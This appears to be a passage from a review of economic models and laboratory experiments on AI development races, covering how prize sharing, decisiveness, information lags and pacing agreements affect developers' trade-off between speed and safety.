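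The result about information, which seems to recommend secrecy, depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Suppose two equally capable developers both choose a safety of 0.8 under winner-take-all. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.4. If A cuts its safety to 0.79, it wins every time and its expected payoff rises to 0.79. B has the same reason to undercut A, and this continues until neither takes any precautions.

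Sharing the reward doesn't stop developers from undercutting each other on safety. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, each developer's expected payoff is 0.6 at the start, and undercutting still raises it to 0.79. The formula gives zero safety when the lead is zero, for every e above zero, so two equal developers would take no precautions even under a 51/49 split.

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, compares this jump in the payoff to a cliff. A tiny increase in risk greatly raises the chance of winning, so it is always worth taking. The post argues that the cliff is unrealistic because a developer that spends less on capability may still get lucky and finish first.

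Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck of this kind to the race. They study two states and replace the certain winner with the logit form, applied to the scores and with its decisiveness written as m. For two equally capable developers who know each other's capability, the equilibrium takes one line to work out. A small cut d in safety raises a developer's chance of winning by m × d/4, which is worth s × e per unit. It costs d in the half of the races that the developer would have won anyway. Setting m × s × e/4 equal to 1/2 gives

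s = 2 / (m × e)

or 1 if that is smaller.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning without precautions against a fully safe equal | Safety at e = 1 | Safety at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When luck affects who wins the race, sharing the rewards makes developers safer even if they are equally matched. Halving either e or m doubles the developers' safety, up to a maximum of 1. Sharing increases safety most in absolute terms when the race is moderately noisy, because developers in a very noisy race are already safe, and those in a race with very little noise remain dangerous unless the rewards are split nearly equally.

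Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect races to be less decisive when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and more decisive when a new technology iterates on an existing one.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn each other's capability may discover that they are close and cut safety sharply, or that they are far apart and compete less. When luck matters, the second effect is larger on average, so revealing every state's capability to all of them is safer than letting each state know only its own. The reverse is true only when decisiveness is high. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in an early draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), gives a simulated example with e = 0.9 in which the ranking reverses at an m of about 6. At that level, a developer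 whose score is half a point ahead wins 95 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's system contribute to the risk, and find that this makes the race more dangerous. If overall safety is the average of the two developers' levels, each developer's safety in the example falls by half, from 0.4 to 0.2, at m = 5 and e = 1. At e = 0.5, it falls by only a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, because a developer that shares in its rival's success has some reason to protect that success.

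In this model one state wins, and varying e changes the losers' part of the reward. But Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that such races are about dividing a reward at all, since a powerful military technology could suddenly shift power to whoever gets it first. A company's profits seem easier to divide than a military advantage.

### A reckless rival

The forum post gives a general rule for two developers with fixed budgets. A developer should move resources from safety to capability if

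(relative fall in its safety) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − α × β

where α is the value of a rival's safe success divided by the value of its own, which is 1 − e in the earlier notation. β is the rival's safety divided by its own.

Suppose moving some staff would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent and lower its safety from 0.80 to 0.79. These are relative changes of 2 and 1.25 percent, so the left side is 1.25/2, or about 0.63. Under winner-take-all, α is zero and the right side is 1, so the developer should move the staff. If losers get half as much as the winner and the rival is equally safe, the right side is 0.5 and the developer should not move them. If losers still get half but the rival's safety is only 0.4, the right side is 0.75 and the developer should move them.

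Even complete sharing doesn't guarantee complete safety against a careless rival. Suppose α is 1, so the developer doesn't mind who succeeds. It starts with a 10 percent chance of winning and a safety of 0.9, while the rival's safety is 0.3. As it copies more of the rival's spending, its chance of winning and its safety change linearly, the first rising to 50 percent and the second falling to 0.3.

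The post's answer for this kind of case was wrong, and a reader corrected it in the comments. The developer should shift resources from safety to speed until its chance of winning is 25 percent. In this example, its safety is then 0.675, and the chance that the race ends well rises from 36 to 39 percent. If it copied the rival completely, that chance would fall to 30 percent. A safety-minded developer therefore has a real reason to race, but only to a limited extent and only if the rival is actually reckless.

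### Why a fragmented market races harder

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Putting more of the budget into safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival and makes the firm less likely to be first.

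They find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, and that firms in larger markets race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A much simpler contest with invented numbers produces both effects. It leaves out the date of arrival, and its assumptions are these:

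- The firms have equal budgets, and each one's chance of being first is its part of total spending on speed.
- The chance of disaster is the fraction of the winner's budget that went to speed.
- The prize is worth 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1.
- A firm gets nothing if no one builds AGI.

| Firms | Budget spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
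| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

When n firms spend equally, a little more speed raises a firm's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (n − 1)/n². The firm's lower safety matters only when it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Both numbers fall as more firms enter, but 1/n falls faster, so each firm trades away more safety for speed.

All four firms in the table would be better off if nobody raced. Yet a firm that spends nothing on speed while the other three keep racing expects −0.27, much worse than −0.09, because it still suffers any disaster its rivals cause but gives up its chance at the prize. In an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda also says that firms race because other firms do.

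In the comparisons they report, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of firms and their resources, but the reward always goes to whoever is first. Dividing the reward differently has a large effect in the simple contest. If the winner gets 55 and each of the three losers gets 15, the four firms spend 16 percent on speed instead of 27, and each expects a gain of 0.05, so sharing brings the contest back below its critical size. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race over time, also concludes that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first.

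Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size, and according to the school's article, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. The article also says that if one firm can credibly commit to moving cautiously, the others respond by slowing down too. A firm that calls for regulation while investing billions may then want a rule that binds its rivals as well.

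### When any developer can cause the disaster

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. The least restricted system determines the risk, whether or not its developer wins.

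If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete under the ratio form, with a decisiveness that Polborn writes as α (unrelated to the α in the forum post). Developers value a catastrophe at −1, losing at 0 and winning at π. A developer with π = 0.1 would accept at most one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points.

In any equilibrium with fixed choices, all developers choose the same restrictions, because a developer stricter than its most careless rival could loosen its restrictions to match and improve its odds without adding risk. The developer with the highest π decides how careless everyone is, because it has the most to gain from loosening them further. Making the other developers more cautious has no effect.

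To find the level of risk, suppose the chance P of a catastrophe rises linearly as restrictions loosen. If N developers have the same restrictions and one loosens its own by 1 percent, its gain is proportional to α × π × (N − 1)/N². Its loss is proportional to (1 + π/N) × P/(1 − P), where 1 + π/N is what it would lose in a catastrophe. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives P in the best equilibrium. (Having no restrictions at all is also always an equilibrium, because one developer can't reduce the risk by restricting itself when the others don't.) For Polborn's example of π = 0.1, the formula gives the following results.

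| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two developers are the worst case whenever π is at most 1. As more enter, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins, as in the fragmented market. In that market, the harm a developer expects from its own carelessness also falls quickly, because carelessness harms it only when it wins. Here carelessness endangers a developer even when it loses, so the expected harm hardly falls.

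Advice on mergers therefore depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the first AGI can cause a disaster, having fewer firms is safer in these models. If any firm's system can cause one, reducing five firms to two may increase the danger, and only merging them all into one would end the race.

Decisiveness (α) affects the chance of catastrophe more than the number of developers does. With two developers, lowering α from 30 to 3 cuts that chance from 42 to 7 percent. Polborn allows the formula to be read as giving shares of the reward instead of chances of winning it. On that reading, a low α means a stronger developer gets only slightly more than a weaker one. Polborn therefore varies how the reward is divided, but in his formula more equal sharing and more luck are the same change.

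### Developers that copy success

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents an evolutionary model in which developers repeatedly meet in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions and others never do. The strategies of successful developers spread by imitation, and the model doesn't assume that developers calculate their best choice.

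Each race takes many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost c per round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances at speed v > 1. The developers divide profits of b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish gets a large prize B, which is split equally if developers tie. With probability p, an unsafe developer loses everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues use b = 4, c = 1, a prize of 10,000 and a race that takes 100 rounds at speed 1. The table shows the average payoff per round under these values, along with two added assumptions, a speed of 1.5 and a 50 percent risk.

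| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but whichever kind of rival a developer faces, it does better by being unsafe. Imitation therefore spreads unsafe development. If the prize is much larger than the running profits, this conflict exists when the risk p lies between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), which is 33 to 78 percent at a speed v of 1.5. Above that range, the risk is high enough for safe development to spread. Below it, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group.

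The division rule is fixed, and developers that finish together split the prize. A safe developer never finishes together with an unsafe one, so the race between them is winner-take-all. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar rule for ties in a race game played by people and AI models.

Suppose the rule is changed so that the slower developer gets a quarter of the prize even if the winner suffers a setback. At a speed of 1.5, the range in which unsafe development spreads against the group's interest then shrinks from 33–78 percent to 33–53 percent, because the safe developer no longer gets almost nothing. We can infer little from this about shared catastrophes, since in this model a setback harms only the unsafe developer.

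Han and colleagues also test a strategy that plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. It makes no difference here, although similar strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games. They then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. Punishment can make safe development spread throughout the range of conflict if it is strong enough to halt both developers. It can also suppress fast development that would have benefited the group, a problem that rewarding safe developers avoids.

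## Dynamic race models with a shared catastrophe risk

Developers in the one-shot race models choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what a rival does. Real races last for years, and a developer that sees a rival stop may be willing to stop too. Three papers from 2026 model the race over time. In each, a catastrophe ends every developer's profits, whoever caused it. The hazard is the rate at which the catastrophe arrives, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.2 per year means about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. All three papers assume their hazards, so their numbers illustrate how the parts of a race interact and are not forecasts.

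### When two developers stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two developers advance at the same fixed speed, so each developer's level of technology equals the time it has spent in the race. Each developer decides only when to stop. It can't restart, and it sees immediately if its rival stops. The risk of catastrophe at each moment depends on the more advanced of the two systems and disappears once both developers have stopped. The risk would disappear in this way if disaster struck on crossing some unknown level of technology, since levels already passed safely would remain safe to use. Developers that stop keep earning profits from what they have built.

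In the paper's leading example, developer i has reached level x_i and earns profits at a rate proportional to

e^(b·x_i) × e^(g·x_i) / (e^(g·x_1) + e^(g·x_2))

The fraction is the logit form, read as a share. At level t, the hazard is h·e^(a·t). The four constants are:

- b, how fast the value of a developer's own product grows as it advances
- g, the decisiveness of the split, with g = 0 giving each developer half whatever its level
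- h, the hazard at the start of the race
- a, how fast the hazard rises as the technology advances

Suppose the developers are level and A considers going slightly further while B stays where it is. A's profits grow at rate b because its product improves, and at rate g/2 because its share rises. (A logit share s grows at the proportional rate g × (1 − s), and here s is 1/2.) A will keep these higher profits for as long as it survives, so going further raises the value of its whole future at rate b + g/2. It also exposes that future to the hazard. A therefore wants to stop when

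h·e^(a·t) = b + g/2

Solving for t gives

ceiling = (1/a) × ln((b + g/2) / h)

or zero if the hazard already exceeds b + g/2 at the start.

No equilibrium takes the technology past this ceiling. At the ceiling, a developer wants to stop if its rival has stopped. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on. Before the ceiling, each continues as if the other were about to stop. The g/2 in the formula is a gain in share that neither developer gets, because they advance together and their shares stay equal.

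The paper also shows that the leading developer goes at least as far as a developer without an active rival would. The table uses the paper's values of b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and h = 0.2. Its last column gives the total hazard accumulated on the way to the ceiling, which equals (b + g/2 − h)/a.

| Decisiveness g | Lower limit | Ceiling | Chance of catastrophe if both reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
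| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the split of rewards does not depend on performance, competing developers advance the technology no further than a monopolist would. They still accept a 22 percent chance of catastrophe, because better products earn more and the developers risk only their own profits. At g = 1, the ceiling is more than three times as high.

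The lower limit eventually falls as g rises, because a developer far ahead already has almost the whole market and gains little by going further. With these values, when g is above about 1.8, one developer stops early in the paper's computed equilibrium and the other continues to a point below the ceiling. The 94 percent in the last row is therefore an upper limit.

### When a rival's stop is hard to see

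A developer can't easily tell whether a rival has stopped training larger models. The paper next adds a random delay before the rival learns of a stop. During the delay, the developer that stopped loses ground to its rival, and the hazard continues.

In one example, the hazard is always 1, the discount rate is 0.1, a developer's own progress raises its profits at rate 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate 0.25. Both developers would do best to stop immediately. If they do, each has a future worth 1/0.1 = 10 times its current rate of profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each has a future worth only

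1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18

A developer that stops first gets 3.24 if news takes 2 units of time to arrive on average. If news takes 15 units, it gets 1.18, no more than it would from racing.

When the average delay is longer than 15, racing until catastrophe is therefore an equilibrium, although each developer would be more than eight times better off if both stopped. Other equilibria exist, in which the developers may stop together. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium in this example ends with both developers stopping, but each prefers that the other stop first, because the second to stop gains a lead before the news arrives. They keep racing for a time roughly proportional to the delay, so they come close to the ceiling when news arrives quickly.

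The longest delay that rules out racing forever is

(hazard − own gain + rival's harm) / (discount rate × own gain)

or (1 − 0.5 + 0.25)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 15 in the example. Doubling the hazard raises it to 35. More dangerous technology makes restraint easier to sustain here, because racing is worth less to both developers.

### When a rival might never stop

Developers may also doubt that a rival would respond sensibly. Suppose each is either rational or reckless, and a reckless developer never stops. If news takes 2 units of time on average, the outcome in the same example depends as follows on how likely each developer thinks it is that its rival is rational:

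- Below about 9 percent, rational developers race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes increasingly unlikely. At 50 percent, two rational developers do so at most 4.4 percent of the time.

These low thresholds depend on a hazard so high that racing is almost worthless. Lowering the hazard to 0.6 eliminates the middle range, and developers then race forever unless each believes its rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

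Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse when trust is low. Two developers will stop together only if neither prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other stopped, and faster news makes waiting for confirmation more attractive. Suppose each thinks its rival is 8.3 percent likely to be rational. They can stop together if the average delay in the news is a little longer than 2.3 units of time. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would follow so quickly.

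The ceiling depends on the assumption that danger ends when development stops. If a system remains dangerous while it is in use, stopping prevents only further increases in the hazard. A developer then compares b + g/2 with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the example with g = 1, the first quantity is 0.8 and the second cannot exceed a = 0.4, so the race has no ceiling. A higher hazard at every level would also prolong a race instead of shortening it, because developers that already face great danger have less expected future value to lose.

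The ceiling also disappears if developers can restart after stopping. The threat to resume racing could then support either an earlier stop or a race past the old ceiling.

### What a month of delay is worth

Delay has a further benefit in Gan's model, because safety research continues while capability research slows. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

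Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers the hazard of every later system. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but it also spends more months operating dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge lowers hazard by more than the extra months raise it. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the hazard summed over the whole period. A value of 1 percent means the month lowers this total by 0.01.

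A developer accepts the delay if the value of a month meets a hurdle that depends on who decides and how the prize is divided. To derive the hurdles, suppose each developer has a business worth 1 and competes for a prize worth 3. Three evenly matched developers each win with probability 1/3, so each expects 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 if there is no catastrophe. All discount the future at 0.25 percent a month.

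Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three developers, an extra month delays them equally and leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Discounting over that month lowers each developer's value by 0.25 percent. Each also gets the full reduction in hazard, so the delay benefits them if that reduction is worth more than 0.25 percent of their value.

If each developer chooses for itself and the prize is awarded by a lottery that ignores arrival dates, a developer still loses 0.25 percent by delaying a month. But its own systems cause only a third of the industry's hazard, so the month reduces the total hazard by only a third as much. A month must therefore be three times as valuable to justify the delay, which raises the hurdle to 0.75 percent.

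In the actual race, developers that arrive earlier are more likely to win. Gan uses the logit form with a decisiveness of 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Starting from a tie, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by

0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1.67 percentage points

For a prize of 3, the developer loses 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the 2 it expects. Adding 0.25 percent for discounting gives 2.75 percent. The developer again reduces only its own third of the hazard, so the hurdle is three times this, or about 8.3 percent.

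For N developers, the same steps give

hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × π

where r is the discount rate, k is the decisiveness and π is the prize's part of the industry's total value, which is 3/6 here.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, half the decisiveness | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
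| Racing, twice the decisiveness | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares change far more than the arrival dates, because computing power in the model doubles every six months and research speed rises with only the square root of the computing power it uses. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by about four months. Few governments would impose a rule that cut research almost to zero, so Gan also considers a common rule that can delay arrival by at most a year. That rule sets the research share at 7.7 percent and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

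The hurdle formula also applies to the division of the prize. If the developers split half the prize equally, whatever their arrival dates, and compete only for the rest, the contested part of industry value falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Since k and π enter the formula only as a product, this has the same effect as halving the decisiveness, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Splitting the whole prize equally lowers it to 12 percent, the same as with no contest.

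In this model, developers race harder when there are more of them. If the industry's hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four developers put in 95 percent, the maximum, and face an 81 percent chance. If each entrant brings its own hazard, developers may do less research as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, up to five developers. Hazards add up in this model, whereas in Polborn's one-shot model the least careful developer alone determined the risk, so it was highest with two developers.

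### The inputs behind the 75 percent

The racing row of the table contains inputs, not predictions. Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes a racing share of 50 percent and sets the decisiveness at 0.075, the value at which three racing developers would choose that share. The fit determines only the product of k and π, so Gan also had to assume the size of the prize. The other rows follow from these choices.

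If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no level of decisiveness makes 50 percent the equilibrium share, because discounting and the neglected hazard alone would push developers beyond 50 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a takeoff at full speed, where the danger should be greater, but they suggest that the baseline is an extreme case. There is also no such level of decisiveness for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months.

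The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points by removing both the contest for the prize and each developer's neglect of the hazard it imposes on the others. The contest's share of this reduction depends on which of the two is removed first. If we remove the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If we first make each developer count all the hazard from its own research, the hurdle falls to 2.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction.

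| | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's part of the reduction, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the better odds of winning, so removing either force alone has a large effect. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe (second column), the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average. The claim that competition for the prize causes most of the danger therefore depends on both the order and the assumed chance of catastrophe.

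### Safety requirements, restraint and open publication

In Gan's model, developers race faster when each must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the extra safety knowledge outweighs the greater speed. A 10 percent safety share lowers it only to 67.5 percent. If developers spent 25 percent on safety and also followed a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

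Gan uses these figures to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on their models
- a team that checks that the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent board committee

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops. In the model, it leaves the racing hurdle at 8.3 percent. Audits could reduce the danger by leading companies to do more or better safety work, as the 25 percent requirement does, but they would not slow the race, even if the four layers were compulsory. The model does not cover how well the audits work.

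A voluntary promise to slow down would work less well than the common rule. Under that rule, the value of a month is only 0.25 percent, so any developer would gain by speeding up again. If one developer kept its promise and cut research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. A binding rule on research speed would raise questions under competition law, because it limits what rival companies do. Gan argues for treating such rules differently from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

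Open publication removes both forces without a rule on speed. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them advance together, so nobody can get ahead and the prize no longer rewards speed. A developer that does less research also slows the whole industry, which reduces the industry's hazard. The hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, the same as under the common rule.

This result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A delay gives them a head start for as long as it lasts, and any research they keep secret gives them a reason to race again. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also have access to the published findings. It treats the danger as developers losing control of their own systems, so it does not count harm from other people misusing the published research.

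### Pacing when the newest systems are hidden

In Gan's model, developers can't react when a rival breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, two developers can switch at any moment to any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed below 1. There is a risk of catastrophe only while the leading system is above the level that safety research can handle, and the risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

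Pacing here means advancing together with safety. The AI Futures Project uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" more broadly, to mean controlling when AI systems above a chosen capability level appear in a country or in the world.

Suppose safety advances at speed 0.5, a developer's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1. Each developer's profits grow at rate (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 if both race and (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 if both pace. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to profit growth, so if the hazard is below 0.5, each developer prefers to race and no agreement to pace can hold.

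If its rival will race anyway, a developer that slows to speed 0.5 gives up progress of its own worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing is therefore still its best reply up to a hazard of 1. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing throughout is not.

With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each developer's future is worth 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race. A developer that paces while the other races gets 0.333. Both developers would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down if the other will race regardless.

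The developers can sustain pacing by threatening to race if either of them speeds up. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient developers all make pacing easier to sustain. But the threat works only if each developer can see what the other is doing, and AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. The paper models this as a fixed lag, during which the rival cannot see a new system and the system earns no profits and creates no danger. A developer that breaks the agreement can build a lead during the lag and keep it after its rival starts to race.

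Under the paper's condition, companies can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9. The limit falls to 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 and to zero at 0.5. These units are long, because at a discount rate of 3, a profit that arrives one unit later is worth only 5 percent as much. If the hazard is at least 1, companies can sustain pacing at any lag, although racing together also remains an equilibrium when capabilities are hidden. The paper suggests that companies could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, to track their internal systems.

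The model has no formula for dividing a prize, but we can translate its gains into one when developers are close to level. In the notation of *Racing to Ruin*, a developer's own progress raises its profits at rate b + g/2, and a rival's progress lowers them at rate g/2. Rates of 2 and 1 therefore correspond to b = 1 and g = 2. A more equal split with g = 1 would change the rates to 1.5 and 0.5. Pacing could still hold only above a hazard of 0.5, because the difference between the two rates is the same. But the hazard above which racing throughout stops being an equilibrium would fall from 1 to 0.75, so pacing at a hazard of 0.9 would hold at any lag. More equal sharing could therefore make a promise to pace more secure, but it would not make pacing possible at hazards where it was impossible before. The translation is rough because a logit share levels off as a lead grows, whereas profits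 in this model do not.

### Where the three models disagree

| | *Racing to Ruin* | Gan | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the main example | Two | Three | Two |
| What each one chooses | When to stop for good | One research share for the whole period | Its speed at every moment |
| What reduces the danger | Both developers stopping | Safety knowledge, which grows with time | Safety research catching up |
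| Response to a rival's slowdown | Stops after the news arrives | None during the race | Can change speed when it sees the slowdown |
| Restraint without an outside rule | Possible with fast enough news and enough trust | Fails unless developers publish everything | Possible if the hazard is high enough |

In all three models, developers race because a lead brings private rewards while others share the danger. In the papers that use a logit split, making the split less decisive reduces how far or how fast developers go. Each model includes only the developers' own losses, so developers take more risk than they would if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

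*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin* reach different conclusions about whether more information helps. In the first, both developers are rational and can speed up again, and a shorter information lag always makes pacing easier. In the second, faster news can destroy an agreement between developers that distrust each other, because it tempts each of them to wait for the other to stop.

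The models differ most on voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, a pledge to limit speed fails because breaking it has no consequences during the race, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the rival's response can be enough to enforce it. Whether real developers could enforce such a pledge depends on how dangerous they believe the race is for themselves and how quickly they would notice cheating. Gan notes that the White House Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. An auditor who reported only to a company's board would not help rivals notice that the company had sped up.

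## Laboratory experiments on prize division and unsafe racing

In theory, competitors choose the most profitable level of effort. Economists test this by paying people to play simplified contests. Participants usually buy effort with money, so the experimenter knows exactly how much each one put in, whereas outsiders rarely know how much effort a company puts in. But the stakes are only a few dollars and many participants are students, so the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to AI developers than its size.

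### One contest under three division rules

Cason and colleagues had 144 undergraduates compete in pairs for a prize of 100, worth $2.50. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost of effort²/100. A computer multiplied that effort by a random number to get the student's performance. The number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions (low noise) and between 0 and 2 in the rest (high noise). Every student played 20 rounds under each of these rules, with a new random opponent each round:

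- The better performer wins the whole prize.
- A lottery gives one student the whole prize, and each student's chance equals their part of total performance.
- The two students share the prize in proportion to performance.

The table compares average effort with the equilibrium for risk-neutral players. Net gain is a student's winnings minus the cost of effort.

| Rule and noise | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Average net gain | Standard deviation of net gain |
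|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer wins, low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 | 47.1 |
| Better performer wins, high | 50.0 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 49.0 |
| Lottery, low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Lottery, high | 31.1 | 46.1 | 25.8 | 49.5 |
| Sharing, low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 16.5 |
| Sharing, high | 31.1 | 42.4 | 28.9 | 27.2 |

A sponsor with one noisy test would mainly want to compare the first rule, where the better performer wins, with sharing. Sharing lowered effort by 17 points with low noise and 9 with high noise, a little under half the predicted drops of 36 and 19. It still saved the students a lot of money, because high effort is disproportionately expensive. With low noise, a pair spent about 87 of the 100 at stake when the better performer won, and about 46 when they shared.

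In theory, risk-neutral players make the same effort in the lottery as under sharing, but the students worked significantly harder in the lottery at both noise levels. Models that treat the two as interchangeable may therefore miss an effect of sharing on effort.

More noise lowered effort under every rule, although the small drop under sharing was not significant at the 5 percent level. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt also found less effort with more noise in a 1987 tournament experiment. Neither experiment tested the unusual noise distributions for which Drugov and Ryvkin predict that more noise raises effort.

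### Why people spend too much

The students put in more effort than predicted in the lottery and under sharing, which is a very common result. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments on the ratio contest with r = 1. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than in equilibrium. The median excess was 72 percent, and in several experiments participants lost money on average. *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) still describes overspending as widespread.

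Wrong guesses about the opponent can't explain overspending. In the two-developer contest for a prize of 100, each developer spends 25 in equilibrium. If A expects B to spend more or less than 25, A does best by spending less than 25 itself. For example, if A expects B to spend 50, its best reply is 20.7. People also overspend when they see their opponent's choice before making their own.

Mistakes in choosing one's own effort explain overspending better. Someone who chooses at random will on average pick the middle of the allowed range, which is often above the equilibrium. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is 22.5. Participants who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those limited to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The two experiments in the review without significant overspending also had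 low spending limits. However, a larger budget may also lead people to spend more by making them feel richer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mistakes.

Some of the results in the table above are also consistent with mistakes. The students' average effort deviated from the predictions toward 50, the middle of their range. It was lower than predicted when the prediction was 70.7 and higher when the prediction was 31 or 35. But mistakes alone do not explain why the lottery produced more effort than sharing, because any given choice had the same expected payoff under both rules.

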